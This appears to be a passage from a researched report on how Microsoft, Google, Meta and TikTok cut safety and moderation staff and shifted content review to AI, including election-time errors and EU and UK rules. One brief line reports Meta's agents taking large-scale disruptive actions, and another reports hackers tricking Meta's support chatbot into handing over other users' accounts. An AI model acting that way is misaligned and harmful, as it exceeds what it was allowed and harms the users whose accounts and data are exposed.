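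Those totals are far beyond what a team of seven could have managed, but they do not show how often a review changed or stopped a launch. Kevin Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, jointly lead a Responsible AI Council that ranks above the reviewers. Scott's position gives the council authority over engineers. He is also one of the two executives whose demand for speed Montgomery cited in 2022.

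Bing Image Creator now uses Microsoft's own MAI-Image-2 model. The model's developers listed explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks to work on. The list does not include the imitation of living artists, the subject of the 2022 memo, though Microsoft may deal with it elsewhere.

A Google DeepMind forum called Launch Review approves new models, while applications go through central risk reviews and several specialised forums, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence. Google says its expert reviewers still follow its AI principles, which it loosened in 2025. A red team, which attacks Google's own systems to find weaknesses, completed over 350 exercises on harmful content in 2025.

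### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Outsiders cannot attend these reviews, so they depend on what the companies publish about them. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

Doshi, by then head of product for Gemini, replied on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish a model card when it launched the production version. Days earlier, however, Google had made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

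Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the documentation "meager". Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments. On 28 April it added detailed test results, which showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The new version also mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

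PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, made a formal complaint about these events. Its background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, links to archived copies of the model card, so readers can check that the first version did not mention outside testing. The group called a protest for 30 June, and its British members emailed their MPs. On 29 August it published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

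The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. It also asked the company to name the outside testers and say when they did their work, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

The parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies had accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), which reproduces the text, supports only part of the accusation. Companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to report its capabilities publicly, but the commitments set no deadline for reporting. Google said it had tested the model before release. The late model card was therefore not a clear breach, and even PauseAI said only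 that the delay violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks.

The stronger charge concerned Google's promise to explain "how, if at all" outside bodies such as governments take part in assessing risks. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google also did not state in its later reports whether any government had been involved.

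Google did not answer until August, when a spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its testers had included the institute and three firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google had given the institute the model only after releasing it, so the institute's results could not have influenced the decision to release.

Even this may not have broken the commitments, because they ask companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and mention testing by a company's home government, which for Google is the US government. The letter had no legal force, unlike the notices that eSafety sent to X. It took five months of public pressure to establish when the institute received the model. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation.

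Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3, publishing a safety report at its launch in November 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in the newsletter thezvi that the report still did not name the outside testers. Google's *Progress Report* of February 2026 named the same three firms and said that the UK institute had received early access. These changes meet some of the letter's demands, but the order of events does not prove that the letter caused them.

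### Whether the closures led to product failures

Critics could connect several later failures with the changes to these teams, but in each case the evidence for a causal link is weak.

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot made financial errors in its first demonstrations, and its "Sydney" personality disturbed users until Microsoft removed it, as Gizmodo recounted. Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team afterwards, so the closure cannot have caused these problems. The team's earlier reduction to seven people might have contributed. But the pressure Montgomery described could have led Microsoft both to shrink the team and to rush the product, in which case a larger team might have faced the same deadline.

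The memo about Bing Image Creator is better evidence because it shows that the team identified a specific problem in advance. But the team still existed when Microsoft launched the tool, so if the launch was a mistake, the cause was the team's lack of authority.

In February 2024, within weeks of dividing RESIN, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people because it had produced historically inaccurate images, such as Nazi-era soldiers of various races. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where that was plainly wrong. A RESIN review might have caught the problem, but the timing is the only evidence linking the two events.

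The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card is even harder to attribute to the reorganisation. RESIN's main job was to review projects, and companies with quite different structures also published safety documents that were late or short. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. Competition to release models quickly would explain all three cases.

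## Meta: replacing reviewers with AI

Meta's changes to its safety work affect far more jobs than the closures at Microsoft and Google did. The company is using large language models to replace many of the people who review posts on Facebook and Instagram. It has also broken up its ethics teams, ended its contracts with American fact-checkers and automated many of its checks on new products.

### Changes since 2022

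- 2022: Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which studied the possible harms of new products.
- 2023: It divided its Responsible AI team among other departments.
- January 2025: It announced the end of its US fact-checking contracts. Community Notes, which users write and rate themselves, took their place.
- 2025: It began to automate most risk reviews of new features.
- March 2026: It announced more advanced AI systems for enforcing its rules, and said it would rely less on outside contractors.
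- May 2026: It laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved another 7,000 into AI roles in the same week.

Meta's risk reviews resemble the work of Google's Responsible Innovation team. Human reviewers used to carry out nearly all of them, and product teams needed the reviewers' approval to release an update. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) reported that, according to internal documents obtained by the American broadcaster NPR, Meta might automate up to 90% of these reviews. Meta replied that software would make only "low-risk decisions" and that experts would still examine new or complex issues. But the documents listed AI safety, risks to young people and violent content among the areas for automation. Both statements can be true if many questions in those areas are routine, but then much depends on how Meta decides which questions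 are low-risk.

Zvika Krieger, who ran the Responsible Innovation team from 2020 to 2022, told NPR that some streamlining made sense but that the quality of reviews would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. NPR's report, carried by WYSU (2025), linked the change to competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap.

### Project OT

The layoffs of May 2026 were the first half of a larger plan. In January, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior managers devised Project OT (Organization Transformation). Reuters reconstructed the plan from internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small groups of staff would supervise them. Managers explored cutting some teams by as much as 60%, with layoffs in May and November.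 One human resources executive expected total cuts to match or exceed the roughly 25% of staff that Meta had cut three years earlier.

On 19 May, hours before the first wave, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Reuters could not establish why. By then employees were in open revolt and some investors were questioning Meta's spending on AI, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. An internal post in April had also described the agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

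In June, after the decision, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote that code changes to internal platforms had risen 220% in a year, while changes that gave users new or improved features had risen only 36%. Major technical and security incidents were up 40%. In July Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not developed as quickly as he had expected. Disappointment with the technology is therefore a plausible reason for the reversal, but so is the staff revolt.

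Meta confirmed the two waves and the 60% figure. It said that the figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams, that several major units were exempt, and that it had always considered moving people to other work instead of dismissing them. It declined to name the units, so outsiders don't know whether Project OT would have cut safety teams further. According to APC, the 8,000 people laid off in May included members of Meta's integrity teams, which do much of its trust and safety work.

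### How a language model does a reviewer's job

Meta compares a model's answers with those of its most experienced reviewers before the model makes real decisions, and deploys it only after it has consistently done better than the existing methods, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The models learn partly from decisions human reviewers made on users' appeals. Meta first used Google's Gemini for this work and later told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

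Review usually starts when a user reports a post or software flags it. Even before the new models, Meta's staff did not read every report. The company chose which ones they would read by estimating how serious the threat was and how widely the post might spread, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). Meta would not say how many reports went unread. A language model that reviews those reports does not replace a human reviewer and may be an improvement.

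The model then has to classify the post. Meta's older software often failed to recognise satire or new slang. A language model can assess a post's words alongside context such as profile details and the account's posting pattern. Meta says its new systems understand regional code words and cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its previous systems covered about 80 languages. A model would do better than a reviewer who relies on a translation if it recognised a coded threat such as "bring him flowers", but if it missed the threat, it could make the same mistake on every copy of the post.

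The system then removes the post, restricts it or leaves it up. Meta tracks how accurate the model is so that engineers can correct it. People still write the rules and make what Meta calls the most complex, high-impact decisions, such as whether to inform the police.

Meta says that people make the final decision when a user appeals against the loss of an account, but some users have had a different experience. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband, lost Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers in March 2026, after Meta accused them of fraud. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. It describes the appeal as automated. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to let a person review appeals.

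Meta replied that its older tools, not the new models, had banned Hanson and the four other account holders whose cases the New York Times had raised. That is a fair defence of the new models, but it doesn't explain why the appeal failed. If people decide fewer appeals, Meta will also have fewer new human decisions from which to train its models.

### The 90% target

News reports differ on how much content review Meta intends to automate. Hutchinson applies the 90% target to all content review, and the article's headline applies it to review staff. The figure comes from the Financial Times, which described a narrower goal. According to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), the newspaper reported that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of review in some categories of violation by the end of 2026, up from about half of all review requests in June. heise online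 also limits the target to certain types of content. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* keeps that limit but applies the percentage to employees.

The share of requests that AI handles is a poor guide to the number of jobs lost. If people now decide half of the requests in a category, raising AI's share to 90% would reduce their caseload there by four fifths. But the remaining cases would probably be the hardest, so each would take longer.

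Contractors are the first to lose work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta said in March it would cut back on the outside firms that supply its moderators. The Financial Times reported that the change should save billions of dollars a year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta denies cost is the reason and says the models perform better. TikTok has also been replacing moderators with AI.

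### Meta's tests and its employees' account

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than people and found 10% more real violations. Meta (2026) announced in March that, in early trials, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught. These are promising uses for software because the cases are numerous and many look alike. Political speech is a harder test because a small difference in context can reverse the right answer.

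Employees described a much worse situation to the Guardian on 25 November 2026. They spoke of "skeleton teams" after layoffs that had cut some groups by half or two thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24. (Harrison Dupré took the same article to mean that the groups had kept half or two thirds of their staff.) One employee repeatedly tried to reach colleagues about a problem and found that their teams no longer existed.

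Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Meta designed and scored its own tests, and employees may fear for their jobs. Both accounts could still be true, because a model can make fewer mistakes than reviewers did while the smaller staff takes longer to find and correct those that remain.

Meta also publishes its enforcement precision, the percentage of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reported that this amounted to more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter.

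Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. Facebook's precision had barely changed, but Instagram's share of wrong removals had fallen from a little under 13% to about 8% while models were taking over much of the review work. This is the best published evidence for Meta's side, and it is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in moderation.

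The improvement may have other causes. In 2025 Meta narrowed its automatic enforcement to illegal content and the most severe violations, and removing less content usually means fewer mistaken removals. Social Media Today pointed out that Meta's own detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20% at the same time, leaving more of it for users to find.

Changes in prevalence, Meta's estimate of how often users see content that breaks the rules, could indicate whether the models miss more. For most problems, prevalence stayed about the same in the first half of 2026. On Facebook, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views, which Meta credits to language models. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company had also said it would start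 using AI to help measure prevalence, so part of any change may come from the new method.

### What the average hides

A 13% overall improvement can hide much worse results for a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people review a million posts and get 10% of them wrong in every language. They make 100,000 mistakes, 2,000 of them in the 20,000 posts written in rare languages. A model then reviews the same posts and makes 4,000 mistakes in the rare languages and 83,000 in the common ones. Total mistakes fall by 13%, but speakers of the rare languages are now twice as likely to get a wrong decision.

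AI could equally improve moderation in smaller languages, where Meta often had very few reviewers and a mediocre model may be better than no reader at all. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board counted this among the possible benefits. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) also warns that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urges Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Those results would settle much of the argument. The claim to cover 98% of people online does not settle it, since a system can process a language and still misunderstand it.

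Political cases are too few to affect an average, and the harm often depends on the timing. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for what Meta called "a very brief period", but the company described its mistake rate for the quarter as otherwise consistent. A similar bug in the last week of an election campaign might be just as hard to see in the quarterly figures. Enforcement precision also covers only content that Meta removes, so it excludes posts that Meta leaves up but mistakenly shows to fewer people.

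Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. The count depends partly on how many users know of the group and contact it, so it is better evidence of rising complaints than of Meta's error rate.

### Errors during the autumn 2026 elections

Brazil and the United States both held national elections in autumn 2026. Before their 2018 elections, Facebook set up a "war room" of more than two dozen experts to fight interference. Meta now calls it the Election Operations Center, and software does more of the work.

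On 10 October the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts, and cited an automatic translation that turned "future prisoner", a taunt aimed at Bolsonaro, into "future president". The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not.

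The court ordered Meta on 15 October to treat the two presidential candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later it found the company's first response insufficient and gave it 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either man. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Tens of thousands of ordinary users were still petitioning for human appeals at the time.

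Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes. By early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta, and federal prosecutors had filed a separate civil suit.

The evidence of bias in Brazil is mixed. Electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which is hard to explain by a general fault. But Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The case is only partly about moderation, since the mistranslation came from different software.

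At about 1:30 p.m. on 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition opposed to President Trump. No Kings was holding thousands of events that day to encourage early voting. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account came back after about 90 minutes, but organisers could not post until after 5 p.m. No Kings (2026) concluded that it should not depend on Meta and asked supporters to follow it elsewhere.

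Meta gave two explanations for the suspension. Its spokesman Andy Stone first apologised and said the account had triggered an automated system by posting, sharing or commenting very often. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone said that security systems had detected someone using a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the earlier rate. Because this explanation concerned reading rather than posting, it replaced the first. If it is correct, the suspension came from a security system that looks for unusual account activity and had little to do with the models that replaced content reviewers. Even so, a person who looked at the account before the suspension might have recognised it and asked a colleague.

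Legum describes the suspension as one of a series of errors that affected critics of Trump. In September, Instagram had suspended Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, which Meta also called a mistake. The pattern is suggestive, but Legum selected cases involving Trump's critics, and a fair test would compare them with errors that affected his supporters. Meta told the Guardian that claims of political enforcement were "baseless". Outsiders can do little to check either view, partly because in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many of them had used to follow public posts.

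Shortly before the US midterms, ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) found that platforms were relying more on users' notes and automated systems and had disclosed little about how they tested them. In a passage that Wallace quotes, it warned that using these as the main form of oversight during a fast-moving election "remains an untested proposition". The autumn's errors are an unfavourable first result for these systems, though older systems also made mistakes during elections. McSherry (2026), in *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, argues that perfect moderation at this scale is impossible, but that large platforms still have to come reasonably close when people need good information to vote.

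### What outside groups lost

American fact-checkers lost the income Meta had paid them and a direct way to get a warning label on a false post. The midterms were the first nationwide US vote after the change. Mantzarlis (2026) concludes in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* that amateurs behave differently from professionals. Users attached notes to politicians' posts, but some of the notes did not check a fact.

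Fact-checkers elsewhere may face the same loss. Meta (2026), reporting on the second half of 2025 under the EU's code on disinformation, said it was still evaluating whether to apply its January 2025 changes in the EU. The Oversight Board has agreed to advise on expanding Community Notes worldwide.

The effect on the Trusted Partner programme is less certain. Internews's complaints of long waits date from 2023, and Meta's more favourable figures end in mid-2024. Both predate the layoffs of 2026 and the shift to language models, so they cannot show whether either has weakened the programme. Employees' comments to the Guardian suggest that at least the informal route, through personal contacts, has become worse. "Even if you know someone at Meta", one of them said, it is very difficult to reach a person who can help, especially in a case that depends on nuance.

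Athenia Rodney, who runs the American group JuneteenthNY, found that it had become hard to reach anyone at Meta. Hackers had seized her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Newspapers can take up only a few such cases, so they are no substitute for a working escalation channel.

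Meta's new AI support chatbot can take reports and explain appeals. It answers in seconds and may help many users who previously got no reply. It has also created a new risk. In spring 2026 hackers tricked the bot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Hutchinson puts the number at about 20,000, while Constantin says hackers used the bot against 34,000 accounts.

Outside groups in South Asia got little help from Facebook's reviewers even before Meta began replacing them with AI. When anti-Muslim violence broke out in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, the language of most of the incitement, according to a consultancy hired by Meta and cited by APC. Local groups said that Facebook had largely ignored their reports. The riots reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. Meta apologised two years later.

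In a more recent test, in 2024, investigators submitted 22 advertisements in English and four Indian languages that insulted Muslims in India and called for their killing. Meta approved 14 of them at once and three more after small changes. APC fears that the loss of integrity staff will make such failures more common, but it bases this on Meta's earlier record and does not measure what happened after the layoffs. A model that reads Sinhala, Bengali and Urdu well could catch posts that two overworked reviewers would have missed. But when it misreads a phrase, a Sri Lankan women's group still needs someone at Meta who will listen and has the authority to correct the mistake.

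## TikTok: cutting moderators under European and British law

TikTok said it had more than 40,000 trust and safety staff worldwide at the end of 2023. It has since cut these jobs repeatedly in Asia, Europe and the United States. Several of the largest cuts were in Ireland, Germany and Britain, where safety laws require platforms to moderate content properly. Neither the EU's Digital Services Act nor Britain's Online Safety Act sets a minimum number of moderators, so enforcement depends on regulators noticing when moderation has become inadequate.

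### Layoffs since 2024

- 2024: About 500 employees in Malaysia, most of them moderators, lost their jobs, and TikTok planned large cuts to its British safety teams, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024). Irish media also reported 250 to 300 cuts in Dublin, mostly among staff who handled training and quality, The Irish Times (2025) recalled.
- February and March 2025: In a global round, TikTok cut at least a dozen jobs in Singapore and put about 300 at risk in Dublin, a tenth of its Irish workforce. The Dublin figure comes from Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025), a factsheet by the EU agency that tracks working conditions.
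- July 2025: TikTok planned to close its Berlin trust and safety department, with 150 staff, and to cut 15 jobs in the team for live broadcasts. It employed 400 people in the city, according to Eurofound (2025).
- August 2025: It put more than 400 trust and safety jobs at risk in London.
- July 2026: It laid off about 20 trust and safety staff in Singapore, AsiaOne's *TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring* (2026) reported. It also cut jobs in Malaysia and announced about 300 more losses in Dublin.
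- August 2026: It announced the closure of its office in Nashville, Tennessee, with the loss of 250 jobs, some of them in moderation, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*.
- September 2026: It told Dublin staff of yet another round, only weeks after the last, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

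These numbers can't be added together to get the number of moderators lost, because some of the staff trained moderators or did unrelated work, and some found other jobs in the company. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that the Dublin losses of July 2026 came to about 300, net of 320 new posts TikTok had created there.

### Automation, relocation and contractors

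TikTok says it is moving its safety work to fewer places and using more AI. During the Berlin dispute, according to Net Influencer, it said it wanted to "streamline workflows and improve efficiency" and pointed to the €1.7 billion it was investing in trust and safety that year. In July 2026 it told The Straits Times that the layoffs were part of centralising staff in "key operating hubs", and did not attribute them to AI. In Ireland, Net Influencer reported, it described a shift from "legacy frontline tasks" to specialised jobs that need more judgement.

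TikTok planned to divide the Berlin team's tasks between AI and contractors, according to The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025). Sky News, in a report carried by Radio Royal, understood that agency workers in other countries would replace some of the London moderators. Contractors can be much cheaper. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that some moderators in Colombia working for the outsourcing firm Teleperformance earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, when British moderators earned about £2,000.

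TikTok said in its own report for the end of 2023 that some moderation problems were "highly localised" and required deep knowledge of cultural nuances. The company kept regional policy managers in Dublin partly to supply that knowledge, and to stay in touch with non-profits and other outside experts. A contractor abroad may still know a language as well as the person they replace, and one large site can train people more consistently than five small ones.

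### What the two laws require

The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, what qualifications those moderators have, and the error rates of automated tools. At first, some companies covered only a few languages or gave a single total, according to *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Platforms have had to use standard templates for these disclosures since July 2025.

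Large platforms must also maintain a compliance function, an office independent of the business, with enough authority and resources to check that the company obeys the law. Its officers do not moderate posts, so a platform could keep this office fully staffed while laying off thousands of moderators.

The DSA's duty to address systemic risks is the closest it comes to a rule on staffing. Platforms must assess risks such as harm to children or elections and take reasonable measures against them, which can include changing the resources they devote to moderation. When a member of the European Parliament asked about TikTok, Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, replied that the DSA "does not prescribe any specific rules" on those resources, but that platforms should devote enough to moderate diligently. Platforms must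 also keep some qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints.

Britain's Online Safety Act works through codes of practice written by Ofcom. The code on illegal content recommends that large platforms give their moderation teams enough resources to apply the platform's content policies and meet its performance targets. A company that follows the code counts as complying with the Act, though it may use other methods if they are equally effective. Because the company sets the targets itself, it has some influence over how many moderators it needs. Unlike in the EU, it does not have to publish a table of moderators by language.

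### The fall in Europe's moderators

TikTok's EU reports show a much larger reduction in moderators than its layoff announcements suggest. The figures below come from TikTok's report for 2023, Kroet (2024) and Social Media Today. The count for the second half of 2025 is calculated from the 64 moderators TikTok added in the next six months.

| Period | Moderators for the EU |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 6,287 |
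| First half of 2024 | 6,354 |
| End of 2024 | 5,807 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 |

The number of TikTok moderators fell by 2,133 between the end of 2024 and the second half of 2025. The cuts announced in Dublin and Berlin in 2025 came to about 450 jobs. Including London's cuts would bring the total to roughly 850, if everyone affected there moderated EU content. Most of the fall therefore has another explanation. TikTok may have ended contracts with outside firms, or the new reporting template may have changed who counts as a moderator. Irish unions also accused the company of continuing to dismiss people in small, "quiet" batches.

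TikTok's EU audience grew from 169 million users in the first half of 2025 to 189 million a year later, whereas X's audience shrank, which could justify part of X's reduction.

The total number of moderators can stay stable while the languages they cover change. TikTok's total rose slightly in the first half of 2024, but Kroet reported that the company had fewer moderators for English, French and German and more who worked in no particular language. These moderators review material like photos and profiles.

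The effect on a small language is clearest in Denmark. TikTok had 27 Danish-speaking moderators at the end of 2023 and 11 in the second half of 2025, a fall of 59%, according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026). The total number of EU moderators fell by 42% over the same period, and at that rate Denmark would have kept about 16. Working 40 hours a week with no holidays, 27 people can keep six on duty around the clock, while 11 can keep two or three. The centre was especially concerned because it estimates that children account for 43% of the time people in Denmark are exposed to TikTok.

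The figure of 11 is not unusually low for the industry. TikTok had seven Danish-speaking moderators per million Danish users, compared with six at Facebook and Instagram, three at YouTube and 21 at Snapchat. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had none. TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish in 2023 or 2024, but it could still say that it covered an official language of every EU country because English is official in both Malta and Ireland.

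Counts of moderators per user are also an imperfect guide, because some communities post more than others. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a study of six platforms, found that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per post than English. Researchers could make that comparison only because the DSA had forced companies to publish the numbers.

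### Automated removals and error rates

TikTok's main defence is that software now does most of its moderation. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company removed more than 188 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. In the EU, software removed 49% of the content TikTok took down for breaking its community guidelines in the last quarter of 2023. For the first half of 2026, Social Media Today puts the automated share at 94.1% of about 104 million removals.

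The two EU percentages may not cover the same things. TikTok's 2023 figures left out some features of the app, and its total for early 2026 is almost four times the 27.8 million removals it reported for the first half of 2025. A company can raise its automated share by starting to count a type of content that software handles easily.

Removals that involved a person fell from about 6.5 million in the last quarter of 2023 to roughly 3.1 million a quarter in early 2026, a drop of about half, while the number of moderators fell by 41%. This is consistent with TikTok's account that software has taken over work from people, but also with a smaller workforce finding fewer violations, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Removal counts also omit the videos that moderators review and leave up, which take much of their time.

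When the cuts began, TikTok's software was much better at moderating some subjects than others. In late 2023, the software alone removed 68% of the videos that broke TikTok's rules on mental and behavioural health, but fewer than 1% of those that broke the rules on youth safety (12,001 of 1.9 million). Lynda Ouazar, a moderator at TikTok for three years, told Elton that people "protect the public" from what the software misses, including child sexual exploitation and terrorism.

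TikTok's published error rate for automated moderation fell from 1.4% at the end of 2023 to 0.8% in the first half of 2025, according to the earlier report and TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025). These figures show no sign that relying more on software led to more wrongful removals. In 2023 the rate varied by country, from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. Denmark's was 1.0% and Germany's 2.4%, so having fewer speakers did not necessarily mean a language had more errors.

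The error rate is the share of decisions that TikTok later reversed, so a mistake that the user does not contest will usually count as a correct decision. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok received 1.6 million appeals from people whose content or live access it had restricted, and it reversed about 945,000 restrictions. TikTok warns that some of those reversals answered appeals from an earlier quarter. Reversals were thus common among users who appealed, though rare among all decisions. Like Meta's precision figures, the rate also excludes harmful videos that the software leaves up, which are the main worry when a company cuts moderators.

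Outside experts still seem to get a response from TikTok. In the first half of 2025, it received 82 reports from trusted flaggers and cut its median response time by 20 hours. In the second half, when it had far fewer moderators, it took 62 moderation actions for every 100 items trusted flaggers reported, compared with three at Facebook, according to the Danish centre. With so few reports, a small specialist team could keep handling them this way even after very large layoffs.

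### Strikes and consultations

Unions became some of the best-informed monitors of TikTok's cuts because their members did the moderation. In Berlin, the union ver.di called a one-day strike on 23 July 2025 and another warning strike in September. Ver.di said in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025) that the department included the moderators for the German-speaking region and that contractors worked under much worse conditions. The Brussels Times' *Dutch-language moderators fired by TikTok* reports that the Berlin team also covered Dutch. Ver.di told Desmarais (2025) that the AI models replacing the moderators came from China and that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, had trained them.

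The strikers asked for severance worth three years' pay and a 12-month extension for each affected worker. Ver.di said management was blocking talks on these terms, while TikTok said it was discussing its plan with the works council, the elected body that represents employees. Ver.di's terms would have made the layoffs slower and more expensive, but they would not have obliged TikTok to keep a moderation team in Germany.

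In July 2026 Ireland's Communications Workers' Union published an open letter calling for properly resourced safety departments and closer regulation of TikTok, according to the Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*. The union has an interest in saving its members' jobs, so its warnings about users' safety need other evidence to support them. Its access to the company is still valuable, because Irish employment law requires TikTok to consult staff before collective redundancies. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) reports that redeployment reduced job losses.

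Employment law also gave the public earlier notice than safety law did. The Irish government learned in March 2025 that about 300 jobs were at risk, whereas TikTok's DSA reports show staffing levels only after cuts have been made. In Singapore, where the layoffs of July 2026 took effect immediately, TikTok declined to say how many people had lost their jobs.

### The British inquiry and regulators' powers

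In autumn 2025 the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, joined other unions and campaigners in an open letter to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. They called the London cuts "union-busting" and asked TikTok to reverse them. They also asked the committee to take evidence from union representatives and to consider laws against replacing moderators with AI or moving their jobs abroad.

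The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked TikTok how it would protect users and how the threatened jobs supported moderation. According to The Independent, the committee said the plan "directly contradicts" TikTok's earlier emphasis on human moderators. TikTok replied on 20 October, in a letter the committee published as *Correspondence from TikTok, re* (2025), and Onwurah wrote again eight days later. On 13 November she said the company had "come up empty" when asked to show that the change would not put users at greater risk, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025).

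Convincing evidence would have required a trial in which moderators and software reviewed the same British videos, with a count of what each missed and separate results for subjects such as self-harm. Only TikTok could run such a trial at scale. The committee could publish its criticism but had no power to stop the layoffs.

Ofcom has stronger powers. It can compel companies to provide information and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. But a layoff is not itself an offence under the Online Safety Act, so Ofcom would need to show that the remaining moderation failed to meet the Act's duties.

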